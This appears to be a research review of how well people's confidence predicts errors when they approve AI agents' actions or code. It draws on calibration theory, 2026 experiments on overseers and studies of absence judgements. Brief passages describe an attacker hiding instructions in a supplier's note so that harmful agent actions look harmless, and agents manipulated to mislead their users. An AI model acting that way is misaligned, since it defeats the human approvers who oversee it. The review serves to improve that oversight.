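Suppose an approver judges 600 requests to delete a folder and has a perfectly calibrated inner estimate of how likely each judgement is to be right. This estimate is 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%, with 100 requests at each level. The confidence the approver states differs from the inner estimate by −20, −10, 0, +10 or +20 points, each equally often. These errors have a variance of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same variance Juslin and colleagues estimated from their own data. If an error would take the stated confidence below 50% or above 100%, the approver states 50% or 100% instead.

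| Stated confidence | Number | Right | Share right | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 68 | 57% | −7 |
| 60% | 80 | 52 | 65% | −5 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 80 | 68 | 85% | +5 |
| 100% | 120 | 112 | 93% | +7 |

Of the 120 judgements the approver stated at 100%, 60 had an inner estimate of 100%, 40 had one of 90% and 20 had one of 80%. The approver overstated the last two groups, and no understatements can balance these errors because no inner estimate is above 100%. Across all judgements, the approver is 75% confident and right 75% of the time, so there is no general overconfidence.

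On a harder set, the same approver looks worse. Suppose the inner estimates are 50% for 200 of the requests, 60% for 160, 70% for 120, 80% for 80 and 90% for 40, and never 100%. The approver says 100% on 32 requests and is right on about 27, or 85%. That is within the range of the 1977 results for answers people were certain of, although this approver has no bias. Average confidence is 66% and accuracy is 63%. On an easy set that mirrors the hard one, average confidence would be 84% and accuracy 87%, so the two sets together would show a small hard-easy effect.

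Grouping the judgements by inner estimate instead of stated confidence reverses the result. In the original 600, when the inner estimate is 100%, the average stated confidence is 94%, so the approver seems underconfident about the safest judgements. Erev and colleagues used this kind of reversal to explain why some researchers had found underconfidence and others overconfidence. Studies that start from the true probability tend to find that people are too cautious, while calibration studies, which start from what people say, tend to find overconfidence.

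A tester can look for noise by asking the approver to rate the same prompts again, once they have forgotten their first ratings. In the original example, prompts rated 100% the first time would average about 90% the second time. If the approver were biased instead of noisy, the second ratings would stay high.

Eight of the 120 judgements made with 100% confidence were wrong, so these judgements were right about 93% of the time. The cause of the errors makes little difference to the owner of the folders, but it matters for the remedy. Averaging several ratings reduces noise, but not a bias they all share.

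### Trick questions

Random error doesn't explain why people do worse on some sets of questions than on others. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) offers an explanation based on how people answer when they don't know. A person asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants first tries to recall the figures. If they can, they are certain of their answer, but they sometimes misremember, which is one source of error in answers given at 100% confidence. If they can't, they look for a clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. When only one of two large West German cities had such a team, it was the bigger city in 91% of pairs. Someone who has learned this from experience will pick the city with the team and be about 91% confident.

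That confidence is justified for pairs drawn at random. But a quiz writer likes surprising facts, and may choose pairs that are exceptions to the rule. If half the pairs in the quiz are exceptions, the same person will be right 50% of the time and still 91% confident. They will appear overconfident by 41 points, though they judged the usefulness of the clue correctly.

If overconfidence is an artefact of how researchers select questions, it should shrink when they ask about items drawn at random from a defined group, such as all large German cities. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from random samples. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% for the selected questions and 72% for the random ones, so overconfidence fell from nine percentage points to one.

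Critics had argued that people are less overconfident on random questions because those questions are easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared selected and random sets of equal difficulty, in which people were right about 65% of the time. Overconfidence was ten percentage points for selected questions and five for random ones. The way researchers choose questions therefore affects overconfidence even at equal difficulty, but choosing them at random didn't remove all the overconfidence on hard sets.

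They also took 17 random samples from their own laboratory and corrected them for the ends of the scale and for the double use of accuracy. Before correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every ten-point rise in accuracy. After correction, it fell by two points, which was no longer statistically significant. However, the corrected data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly five points to a slight rise, so they do not show that the effect is gone.

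### Merkle's proof

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, went further and asked when a hard-easy effect has to appear. Let *F* be a person's average confidence on a test and *C* the share they get right. The effect means that overconfidence, *F* − *C*, tends to fall from test to test as *C* rises, so that their covariance is negative:

cov(*C*, *F* − *C*) = cov(*C*, *F*) − var(*C*)

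The right-hand side is negative whenever average confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does. It is negative for someone who states confidence at random, because their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy and only −var(*C*) remains. It is also negative for a perfectly calibrated person, who knows their chance of being right on each question, because luck changes their score without changing their confidence.

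Merkle showed that, for people between these extremes, a hard-easy effect is guaranteed if the variance of their random error is less than the average of *t*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the true chance of being right on an item. If *t* is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, that average is 0.167. Estimates of the error variance run from 0.015 to 0.03, so the effect will appear in almost any realistic test. We therefore can't tell from the effect whether people judge themselves well.

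The guarantee can fail when people are nearly certain of everything. If an approver has a 99% chance of being right on every prompt, *t*(1 − *t*) is about 0.01, which is below those estimates. Merkle set such tests aside because confidence adds little information in them, but routine approvals may be similar. His proof also covers only comparisons between whole tests, not the gap at each level of confidence.

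### What survives the criticism

People who say they are certain are still wrong fairly often. In a survey by BIT, a behavioural research company, respondents who were 100% sure were wrong 15% of the time. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a study of facial melanoma, found that doctors' high-confidence assessments were right 76 to 80% of the time, whatever their level of experience. The critics accept that such errors occur but dispute their cause. Harvey (1997) makes the related objection that supporters of the random-error account seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain.

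Neither noise nor trick questions can easily explain the results of a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, which Plous describes. Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case study in four parts and asked them the same questions after each part. Their confidence kept rising as they read more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Because the questions stayed the same, his choice of questions can't account for the rise in confidence. An approver who reads a long explanation from an agent could likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

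Overconfidence is larger when people give a range for an unknown number. Plous reports that across nearly 15,000 judgements, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but only 68% of the ranges did. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the extra overconfidence in this format to random error, but accept that a modest bias remains. Moore and Healy (2008) call excessive certainty about one's own estimates "overprecision" and find it more persistent than other forms of overconfidence.

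The dispute is less settled for two-choice questions. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) argue that the overconfidence comes from how people think, and cite Griffin and Tversky, who still found overconfidence after changing how they selected questions. Juslin and colleagues had already answered that Griffin and Tversky's topics were hard, with accuracy of 68% at most, so the artefacts alone would predict overconfidence. They found no study with randomly drawn questions where people were significantly overconfident despite answering more than 75% correctly. But Merkle points out that the usual estimate of random error probably includes some systematic bias, so Juslin and colleagues' correction for noise may remove too much.

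Even a real hard-easy effect need not come from a wish to feel competent. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017), 410 people solved increasingly hard word puzzles and chose at each stage whether to take their winnings or risk them. They were underconfident about the easy stage and overconfident about the hard ones. The researchers explain this with a model in which people are unsure of their ability and give too much weight to doubts about their first estimate. In the model, these doubts make people who expect to succeed too cautious and people who expect to fail too hopeful.

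### Physicians on easy and hard cases

Professionals can be just as insensitive to difficulty in tasks with higher stakes than a quiz. In 2013, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received the information in stages, and after each stage they gave possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed the easier cases correctly 55% of the time and the harder ones 6% of the time, but their average confidence was only slightly lower for the harder cases, at 6.4 compared with 7.2.

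Noise can't explain this result. If physicians had known that their chance of being right was about 6%, random errors of the size in the example above would have raised their average stated confidence to about 9%, not 64%. Treating a rating of 6.4 as 64% is questionable, but confidence fell by less than a point while accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, and that comparison doesn't depend on the conversion. A more serious limitation is that the study had only two hard cases, and nearly everyone got each one wrong, so it provides little evidence of how often physicians are badly overconfident in ordinary practice.

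Before they saw the decisive test results, the physicians could ask for further tests, second opinions, referrals or reference material. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. Physicians requested reference material more often for harder cases, so they had at least partly noticed the difficulty. But *Bold and Wrong*, an article by the malpractice insurer CRICO that draws on an interview with one of the study's authors, reports that physicians mostly did not seek more tests or consultations for the hard cases.

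Another experiment, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), found only a weak link between being wrong and wanting help. Medical residents wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did rate the cases they got wrong as more complex. An approval process that relies on people to ask for help may therefore miss many of the cases where they need it.

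### Reading a study of approvals

Researchers who test approvers often write subtle defects by hand and put them in half of the items. As in the folder test, such a high share of bad items can make approvers look overconfident even if their confidence would not be too high at work. Choosing defects that automated tests miss can make approvers look even more overconfident, because developers usually have good reason to be confident in code that passes its tests.

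Hand-picked items can be representative. An attacker who hides instructions in a supplier's note also looks for actions that seem harmless, and will keep using whichever ones people approve. A set of misleading prompts may therefore be closer to real attacks than a random sample of last month's requests, but the random sample is better for studying mistakes the agent makes without being attacked.

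A reader who wants to know whether a study found real overconfidence in sure approvals can check the following:

- How the researchers chose the actions. If they wrote or selected the bad ones, the size of the gap applies only to actions of that kind.
- What share of the actions were bad, and whether the gap remains after recalculating it for the share expected at work.
- Whether a few items account for most of the sure errors. If so, the fault may lie with the information in those prompts.
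- How the researchers measured difficulty or skill. If they used the same answers to measure overconfidence, part of the relationship is automatic.
- Whether people were underconfident at the bottom of the scale by about as much as they were overconfident at the top, as random error would predict.
- Whether people rated any prompts twice, which gives an estimate of the noise.
- Whether a comparison between two screens, or between approvals with and without an agent's explanation, used the same actions in both. If it did, the choice of actions can't by itself explain a difference in confidence.

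## What experiments on people checking AI agents have found

Several experiments from 2026 tested people who check the work of AI agents or the code that language models write. Three recorded both whether people were right and how sure they were. The largest recorded only whether people refused a dangerous command. The experiments provide good evidence that people let many bad actions through, and fairly good evidence that people's confidence does little to indicate when they have done so. There is much less evidence that people are most overconfident in the approvals they feel surest about.

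### How often people approve bad actions

In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a planted, clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

About 17% of testers refused the planted command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Repetition may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click through quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which would make the later group more careless from the start.

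Anthropic reports no confidence ratings, so it is unclear whether the 910 testers who approved the command read it and felt sure or didn't read it at all. Testers also had less to lose than someone working on a real project, since they could damage only a test environment. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether the refusals came from alertness or general caution. Anthropic also makes the product, and it used the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer as the default. A refusal rate of 13.6% is still low, but the rate among people protecting their own files could be quite different.

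The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts in ordinary use is weaker evidence of wrong approvals, because an approver who made no mistakes would also approve nearly every action if almost all were safe. The 39% rejection rate for plans does not measure how well users spot danger either, because users also reject plans when they prefer a different approach.

People refused far more in a test with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry decided whether to allow each action an agent proposed during a simulated day. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of those it required. Their decisions varied widely by action, with 30 of the 34 allowing the agent to phone the airport unasked but only seven allowing it to announce publicly that the user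 was travelling.

Several things may have made these participants more alert than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Seven of the 18 actions were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers might see dozens of ordinary prompts before the dangerous one. The participants had also just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do. No single refusal rate applies to all approvers, so a firm that wants to know its own will have to measure it.

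Records from real projects suggest that people become more lenient towards agents with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The rise also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is evidence against the explanation that the agents simply improved. But the records don't show which approvals were wrong or how sure the reviewers felt, so some of the change could be reasonable trust.

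Feeling prepared doesn't seem to help either. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people working with agents that had been manipulated to mislead them. Most participants said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems with AI, but few noticed anything wrong, and the more confident ones were no better at noticing. The researchers asked about confidence only once, before the tasks, so the result concerns people's general opinion of themselves rather than how sure they were about any particular piece of work they accepted.

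### Sure of work that contains a defect

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 participants about their confidence after each of six short tasks with a coding agent. All participants had at least basic Python programming skills. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automated checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that did not make them fail in the remaining two.

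Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. When the checks passed and the participants were satisfied, they submitted the work and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

Seventy-one tasks with a silent defect produced usable results. Participants repaired the defect in 28 and handed over faulty code in the other 43. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of those 43 failures. Average confidence was 4.25 when they had repaired the defect and 4.05 when they had missed it, so the ratings gave very little indication of which code was faulty.

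Confidence also did not match the difficulty of the task. Only one of 12 people repaired a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, while nine of 12 repaired a billing program that ignored refunds. Average confidence was 4.08 for the timetable and 4.50 for the billing program. Beginners repaired 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers repaired 57%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

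On tasks with a silent defect, at most 45% of sure handovers were right. That figure assumes participants rated all 28 repaired tasks at 4 or 5, which would make 28 of 62 sure handovers right. The study also included 143 usable tasks without a silent defect. If all of those had also ended in correct code and a high rating, 83% of sure handovers across the whole study would have been right. Someone who means "about 80%" by a rating of 4 would then be well calibrated overall, but would still have been sure about the code in most of the tasks where they missed a defect.

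Time spent on a task distinguished found defects from missed ones much better than participants' confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defects they found, so the difference doesn't prove that looking for longer finds more. But a quick handover was still a better sign of a missed defect than a low confidence rating.

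People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also more informative. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 when they had repaired a silent defect and 3.49 when they had missed one. Of the sixteen participants who repaired one defect and missed the other, ten rated their thoroughness higher on the task with the defect they had repaired. But finding a defect is itself a reason to feel thorough, so a question about thoroughness might work less well for someone who has found nothing.

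Confidence may have varied so little partly because participants could keep checking until they were satisfied. Those who had doubts could run more tests before handing over their work, so they too would finish feeling fairly sure. Confidence might have differed more if the researchers had asked about it halfway through. But approvers also normally act once they are satisfied, so that is when an approval process could ask how confident they are.

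### Where the checking broke down

Most participants who missed a silent defect had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages to the agent, their test runs and their edits to work out how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| How the attempt ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks | 23 |
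| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to repair it | 4 |
| The participant repaired the defect | 28 |

The billing program shows how these stages differ. It was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to "check" its code, might not expose this. Testing a cancelled charge would address a real risk, but not this defect. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see evidence of the defect in a balance above zero, but would still have to realise that the balance should be zero and then correct the program.

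In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific risk. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 attempts that produced evidence of it. So people could mostly interpret the right evidence once they had it, but they had more trouble thinking of a test that would produce it. One participant noticed that the supplied example for another task never mixed capital and small letters, tried mixing them, and saw the code fail. Another ran the supplied tests, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct.

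This account relies on what people visibly did, and someone who reads code carefully without typing leaves little trace. Successful attempts contained longer periods without typing. The researchers also wrote the defects themselves, and the differences between tasks were large enough that another six defects could have given a quite different success rate.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with an obvious defect, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so a larger study is needed to measure how fast caution fades.

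### Approvals and refusals judged side by side

Dissanayake and colleagues asked people to rate only work they had accepted, so their study can't show whether confidence is more informative when people reject work. Kaufman and colleagues recorded both acceptances and rejections. They gave 86 Python programmers a function, a description of what it does, and an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers decided whether each assertion was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Half of the assertions were wrong.

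In one example, the function returns the items that two lists have in common, naming each item once. The wrong assertion didn't allow for repeated items, so it would raise an error on a correct answer if the first list contained a shared item twice. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the wrong one rejected it.

Overall, the programmers accepted 73.9% of correct assertions and 51% of wrong ones. Their average confidence was about the same whether they approved or refused an assertion and whether they were right or wrong, with all four averages between 3.98 and 4.14. Their doubts therefore gave them little warning of either kind of mistake.

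As with the coding tasks, time was more revealing. Programmers took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. With correct assertions, they took about as long to accept as to reject. In a follow-up study, ten programmers talked through their reasoning. They often looked for an example that would break an assertion, but mainly after they had begun to suspect it, so they were less likely to run a test that could have exposed an error they hadn't noticed.

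The researchers designed the experiment to study whether comments help, and examined the difference between correct and wrong assertions only after noticing how large it was. The effect is big enough to take seriously, but the finding is exploratory. The functions were also short exercises, and accepting an assertion has no immediate consequence, unlike approving a command that deletes a folder.

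Other evidence suggests that people feel surer when they approve than when they refuse in some settings. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software engineering students used an AI system and judged its output after each exchange. They called 82% of 962 outputs perfect and 17% slightly flawed, and were less confident when they had noticed minor flaws. But the students' own verdict was the only measure of correctness, so the study doesn't show whether their confidence was justified. In the five cases where students reported a major error, their confidence averaged 4.6 out of 5, which suggests that people can also feel sure when they notice a major error.

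*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed researchers about how they had checked code produced with AI. Their confidence in their checks was not reliably related to the methods they described. It was more strongly related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it. The survey relied on recollection and nobody tested the code, so it can't show whether the confident researchers were wrong more often.

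### Help that makes people surer but not more accurate

Extra information can raise confidence without improving decisions. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Programmers who saw good comments were not significantly more accurate than those who saw no comment, although the researchers had expected good comments to help.

Incomplete comments, which left out one of the conditions in the assertion, did some harm. For example, a comment might say that a list must be sorted but not that each item may appear only once. Programmers who saw incomplete comments were significantly less accurate than those who saw exact ones. They were also more confident than programmers who saw no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99) and less accurate (54% compared with 63%), though this difference in accuracy is only suggestive. An approver who reads a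 tidy but partial summary of a command could similarly feel better informed while knowing less about what matters.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with a new display designed to help people find errors. They tested it with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web to answer questions or carry out tasks. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each participant saw four answers in the agent's usual display, which listed its steps alongside screenshots, and four in the new one.

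The new display added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of assumptions the agent had made, each linked to the relevant evidence. The researchers prepared these by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so the checklist showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met.

People took slightly less time with the new display, an average of 221 seconds instead of 233. The difference was larger when they correctly identified a wrong answer, at 230 seconds instead of 271. Their average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60, but their accuracy hardly changed, from 73% to 77%. The reported figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

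The biggest change was in how confident people were about those 11 mistakes. With the old display, average confidence was 5.05 for right approvals and 3.64 for wrong ones, so people had some sense of which approvals were doubtful. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer helped tell right approvals from wrong ones. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, their averages and spread imply that the area under the confidence curve for approvals fell from about 0.76 to 0.48, which is no better than chance.

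With 12 people and 11 wrong approvals per display, these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence in wrong approvals runs from roughly no effect to a very large one. Participants could also search the web, and some redid the task from scratch, which may have evened out their accuracy with the two displays. The result with the old display still counts against the idea that people can never sense their own wrong approvals, though whether they can may depend on what the display shows them.

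Participants' comments help to explain their misplaced confidence. Many checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant accepted the results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

### Which of the three claims the evidence supports

The studies agree that people approve a large share of bad items, but not on how well confidence distinguishes those approvals from good ones.

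| Study | Bad items approved | Average confidence in right approvals | Average confidence in wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 43 of 71 (61%) | 4.25 out of 5 | 4.05 out of 5 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 51% | About 4 out of 5 | About 4 out of 5 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old display | 11 of 24 (46%) | 5.05 out of 7 | 3.64 out of 7 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | 11 of 24 (46%) | 4.71 out of 7 | 4.82 out of 7 |
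| Anthropic | 910 of 1,053 (86%) | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these studies directly supports the calibration claim that overconfidence is greatest at the top of the scale, because none reports the share of right decisions at each level of confidence. Kaufman and colleagues do show overconfidence on average. Their programmers were right about 61% of the time but rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, which would mean at least 80% on any ordinary conversion. However, the gap could be the same at every level of confidence. Its size also reflects a test in which half of the items were bad, and the usual objections to hand-picked questions apply.

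The 34 confident but wrong approvals in the coding tasks come closest to what the claim predicts. They show that confident approvals were often wrong when there was a hidden defect, but not that people overestimated their accuracy more when confident than when hesitant. That comparison depends on how many of the hesitant approvals were right.

The evidence supports the resolution claim better, but only in part. In two of the three studies that measured confidence, it barely distinguished right approvals from wrong ones, and the third found the same with its new display. The results were similar across different tasks and rating scales, so one odd set of questions is unlikely to explain them. A manager therefore has good reason not to treat a confident approval as evidence that the approver would have caught a bad action.

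The evidence is weak for the further claim that confidence is less informative about approvals than about refusals. Only Kaufman and colleagues had many of both, and confidence was equally uninformative for each. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recorded two wrong refusals with the old display and none with the new one, too few for a comparison. For now, the evidence suggests that people checking AI work are often poor at recognizing their own mistakes, whether they approve or refuse. Wrong approvals usually matter more because the bad action then runs, but experiments have not shown that people are worse at recognizing them.

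None of these experiments tested the claim that people re-check approvals they doubted more often than ones they felt sure of. Anthropic's testers made one decision about the planted command. The programmers who accepted wrong assertions decided faster than those who rejected them, but they were no more confident, so confidence can't easily explain why they stopped sooner. The self-reports that Salerno and colleagues collected make the claim plausible but don't test it. Second checks by other people seem to be rare. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, only 2% of researchers' accounts of checking AI code mentioned review by another person.

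## Why it is hard to know that nothing is wrong

Confidence may do so little to identify wrong approvals partly because approving an action means concluding that nothing is wrong with it, and people rarely see direct evidence of that. To refuse an action, they usually need to find only one thing wrong. In simple visual tasks and police line-ups, people's confidence is often a poorer guide to whether they are right when they conclude that something is absent. It isn't clear that the same applies to approvers, who seem surer of themselves than the people in the visual tasks.

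### "I would have noticed it"

Someone who sees a family photograph in a folder knows at once that the agent shouldn't delete it. But if they scroll through the folder and see no photographs, they have to reason that they would have noticed one if it were there. Mazor (2025) argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* that judgements of absence generally combine a failure to find something with a belief about one's own ability to find it.

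Approvers who notice nothing wrong can soundly conclude that nothing is wrong if they would have noticed a problem. In Mazor's example, a shopper who can't smell any durian, a pungent fruit, concludes that the shop has none, then sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. Approvers seldom get a comparable check on themselves, although catching an action planted to test them would provide one.

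Even experts can be wrong about what they would notice. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a small nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, though many of them had looked straight at it.

Absence is easier to judge when people know exactly what to look for and where. Mazor points out that a missing J is obvious between I and K, but not in a jumble of letters. Likewise, an approver can be justifiably sure that a folder contains no image files, but has less reason to be sure that nothing is wrong with deleting it.

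However, approvals don't always rest on failing to find a fault. An approver who checks that the folder's name matches the one the user gave has positive evidence for approving. Some faults are also omissions, as in the billing program that ignored refunds, so a person may have to notice what is missing to refuse.

### Confidence in "absent" answers

In *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020) asked 35 people in a brain scanner whether a patch of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. In a comparison task, the same people judged which way a pattern was tilted. They answered correctly about 75% of the time in both tasks, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after each answer.

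People gave the top confidence rating to 46% of their "present" answers but only 26% of their "absent" answers. Their confidence also separated right from wrong answers less well when they answered "absent". The tilt task showed no such difference between its two answers.

This might reflect a general habit of assuming that nothing is there until something shows otherwise. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, tested that idea in six experiments, with predictions they had registered in advance. In each one, more than 100 people had to tell apart two briefly displayed shapes. One shape either had a feature the other lacked, such as the stroke that turns an O into a Q, or broke an expectation, such as a backwards N.

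In four of the six experiments, people were more confident when they reported the shape with the extra feature. But none of the six reliably showed the predicted difference in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The area under the confidence curve was 0.72 for Q and 0.68 for O, a difference no larger than people's overall pattern of answers would produce. The researchers had expected confidence to be more informative about C than about O, because C's open ends count as a feature, but the area was 0.70 for C and 0.75 for O.

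A seventh experiment returned to stripes and noise. The areas were 0.75 for "present" and 0.68 for "absent", so the method could detect the difference where it existed. Mazor and colleagues concluded that the effect probably comes from early stages of vision, not from reasoning about defaults. That weakens the comparison with approvers, who reason about a command rather than struggle to see it. But the effect also appears outside vision. People are poor at judging whether they are right that an item was not on a list they studied, and Polyanskaya found a similar pattern with everyday sounds.

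### Why absence provides weaker evidence

One explanation is that the evidence varies more when something is present than when it is absent. Suppose each approval prompt arouses some suspicion, and the approver refuses when that suspicion passes a threshold. Harmless prompts all arouse little suspicion, while bad ones range from barely suspicious to glaring. A glaring fault is far above the threshold, so the approver can refuse it with high confidence. Few prompts fall equally far below the threshold, because the absence of a fault is never glaring. Most approvals are therefore close to the threshold, where a prompt with a faint fault feels much like a harmless one.

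Mazor simulates this with two bell curves. When a target is present, the evidence is three units stronger on average and its spread is about 1.4 times as wide. The table uses those figures for 1,000 bad prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, with the threshold that gives the most correct decisions. A decision counts as sure if the evidence is more than two units from the threshold.

| Decision | Right and sure | Right but less sure | Wrong and sure | Wrong but less sure |
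|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 388 | 483 | 0 | 80 |
| Approve | 275 | 645 | 5 | 124 |

This imaginary approver is sure of 41% of refusals and 27% of approvals, a gap close to the one in the brain-scanner study. But only five of the 280 sure approvals are wrong, so uneven spread can explain why people would hesitate to approve, but not why they would often be sure and wrong.

The evidence for this explanation is also partly circular. In the seventh experiment, people with a more uneven spread of evidence showed a larger difference between "present" and "absent" answers (a correlation of 0.64), but the researchers calculated both quantities from the same confidence ratings. The spread could also be reversed for approvals. If attackers make every bad action look ordinary, while harmless ones range from obviously fine to very strange, confidence would be more informative about approvals than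 about refusals.

Whether people's confidence reflects a missed target also depends on why they missed it. Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, describe earlier work in which Kanai and colleagues made targets hard to see in six ways. People's confidence distinguished missed targets from real absences when the difficulty was one of attention, for example because of a second task, but not when the image itself was weak, for example because of low contrast.

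Kellij and colleagues asked 35 students to spot animals in rapid streams of pictures. Some animals were hard to see because the picture was scrambled, and others because they appeared a quarter of a second after another target, while attention was still occupied. Accuracy was about 70% in both conditions. When students answered "no animal", their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right if attention was the problem, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Similarly, an approver may realise that they were distracted, but not that the prompt left out the decisive fact.

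### Witnesses who reject a line-up

In a police line-up, a witness looks at a suspect alongside several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. The witness either picks someone or rejects the whole line-up. Rejecting it resembles approving an AI agent's action, because in both cases the person has looked for something and not found it.

In *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025) tested 456 students in a pilot and three experiments. The students saw a face for one or five seconds, did something else for a minute or two, and then either looked for the person in a line-up or judged whether a single photograph showed that person. The person was present about half of the time. The researchers divided the decisions into low, medium and high confidence, and compared how often the decisions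 in each group were right.

| | Accuracy of picks, from the least to the most accurate group | Accuracy of rejections, from the least to the most accurate group |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 61% to 95% | 73% to 94% |
| Experiment 1 | 64% to 96% | 77% to 92% |
| Experiment 2 | 66% to 93% | 74% to 81% |
| Experiment 3 | 69% to 93% | 60% to 73% |

Accuracy varied with confidence by 24 to 34 percentage points for picks, but only 7 to 21 points for rejections. The number of faces can't be the only reason for this difference, because the pilot used single photographs and still found one.

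In the third experiment, some of the faces students had to remember were blurred or grainy. Even students who were 90 to 100% confident in a rejection were right no more than 73% of the time, so they were overconfident by at least 17 points. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest parallel to the claim that people are most overconfident when they are sure an action should be approved. But the culprit was in the lineup far more often than an agent's action is likely to be bad. The accuracy figures for picks also leave out people who chose a filler, which makes picks look more reliable than they were.

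Fast, average and slow rejections were almost equally accurate, differing by four points at most. In the coding experiments, the time people took was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had found or missed a fault, but that may not be true of other kinds of checking.

Each student made dozens of decisions, whereas a real witness usually makes one. Sauerland, Tupper and colleagues (2023), in *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure*, showed 293 people a film of a theft and then a single line-up. Confidence was again strongly related to accuracy for picks and only weakly for rejections. Three earlier Dutch experiments had found no significant relationship, but none had analysed picks and rejections separately. Dutch guidelines tell police not to ask witnesses how confident they are.

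### Looking for something that is rarely there

Targets were common in these experiments, but bad actions are usually rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on how rarity affects visual search, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that some misses may come from a habit of answering "absent".

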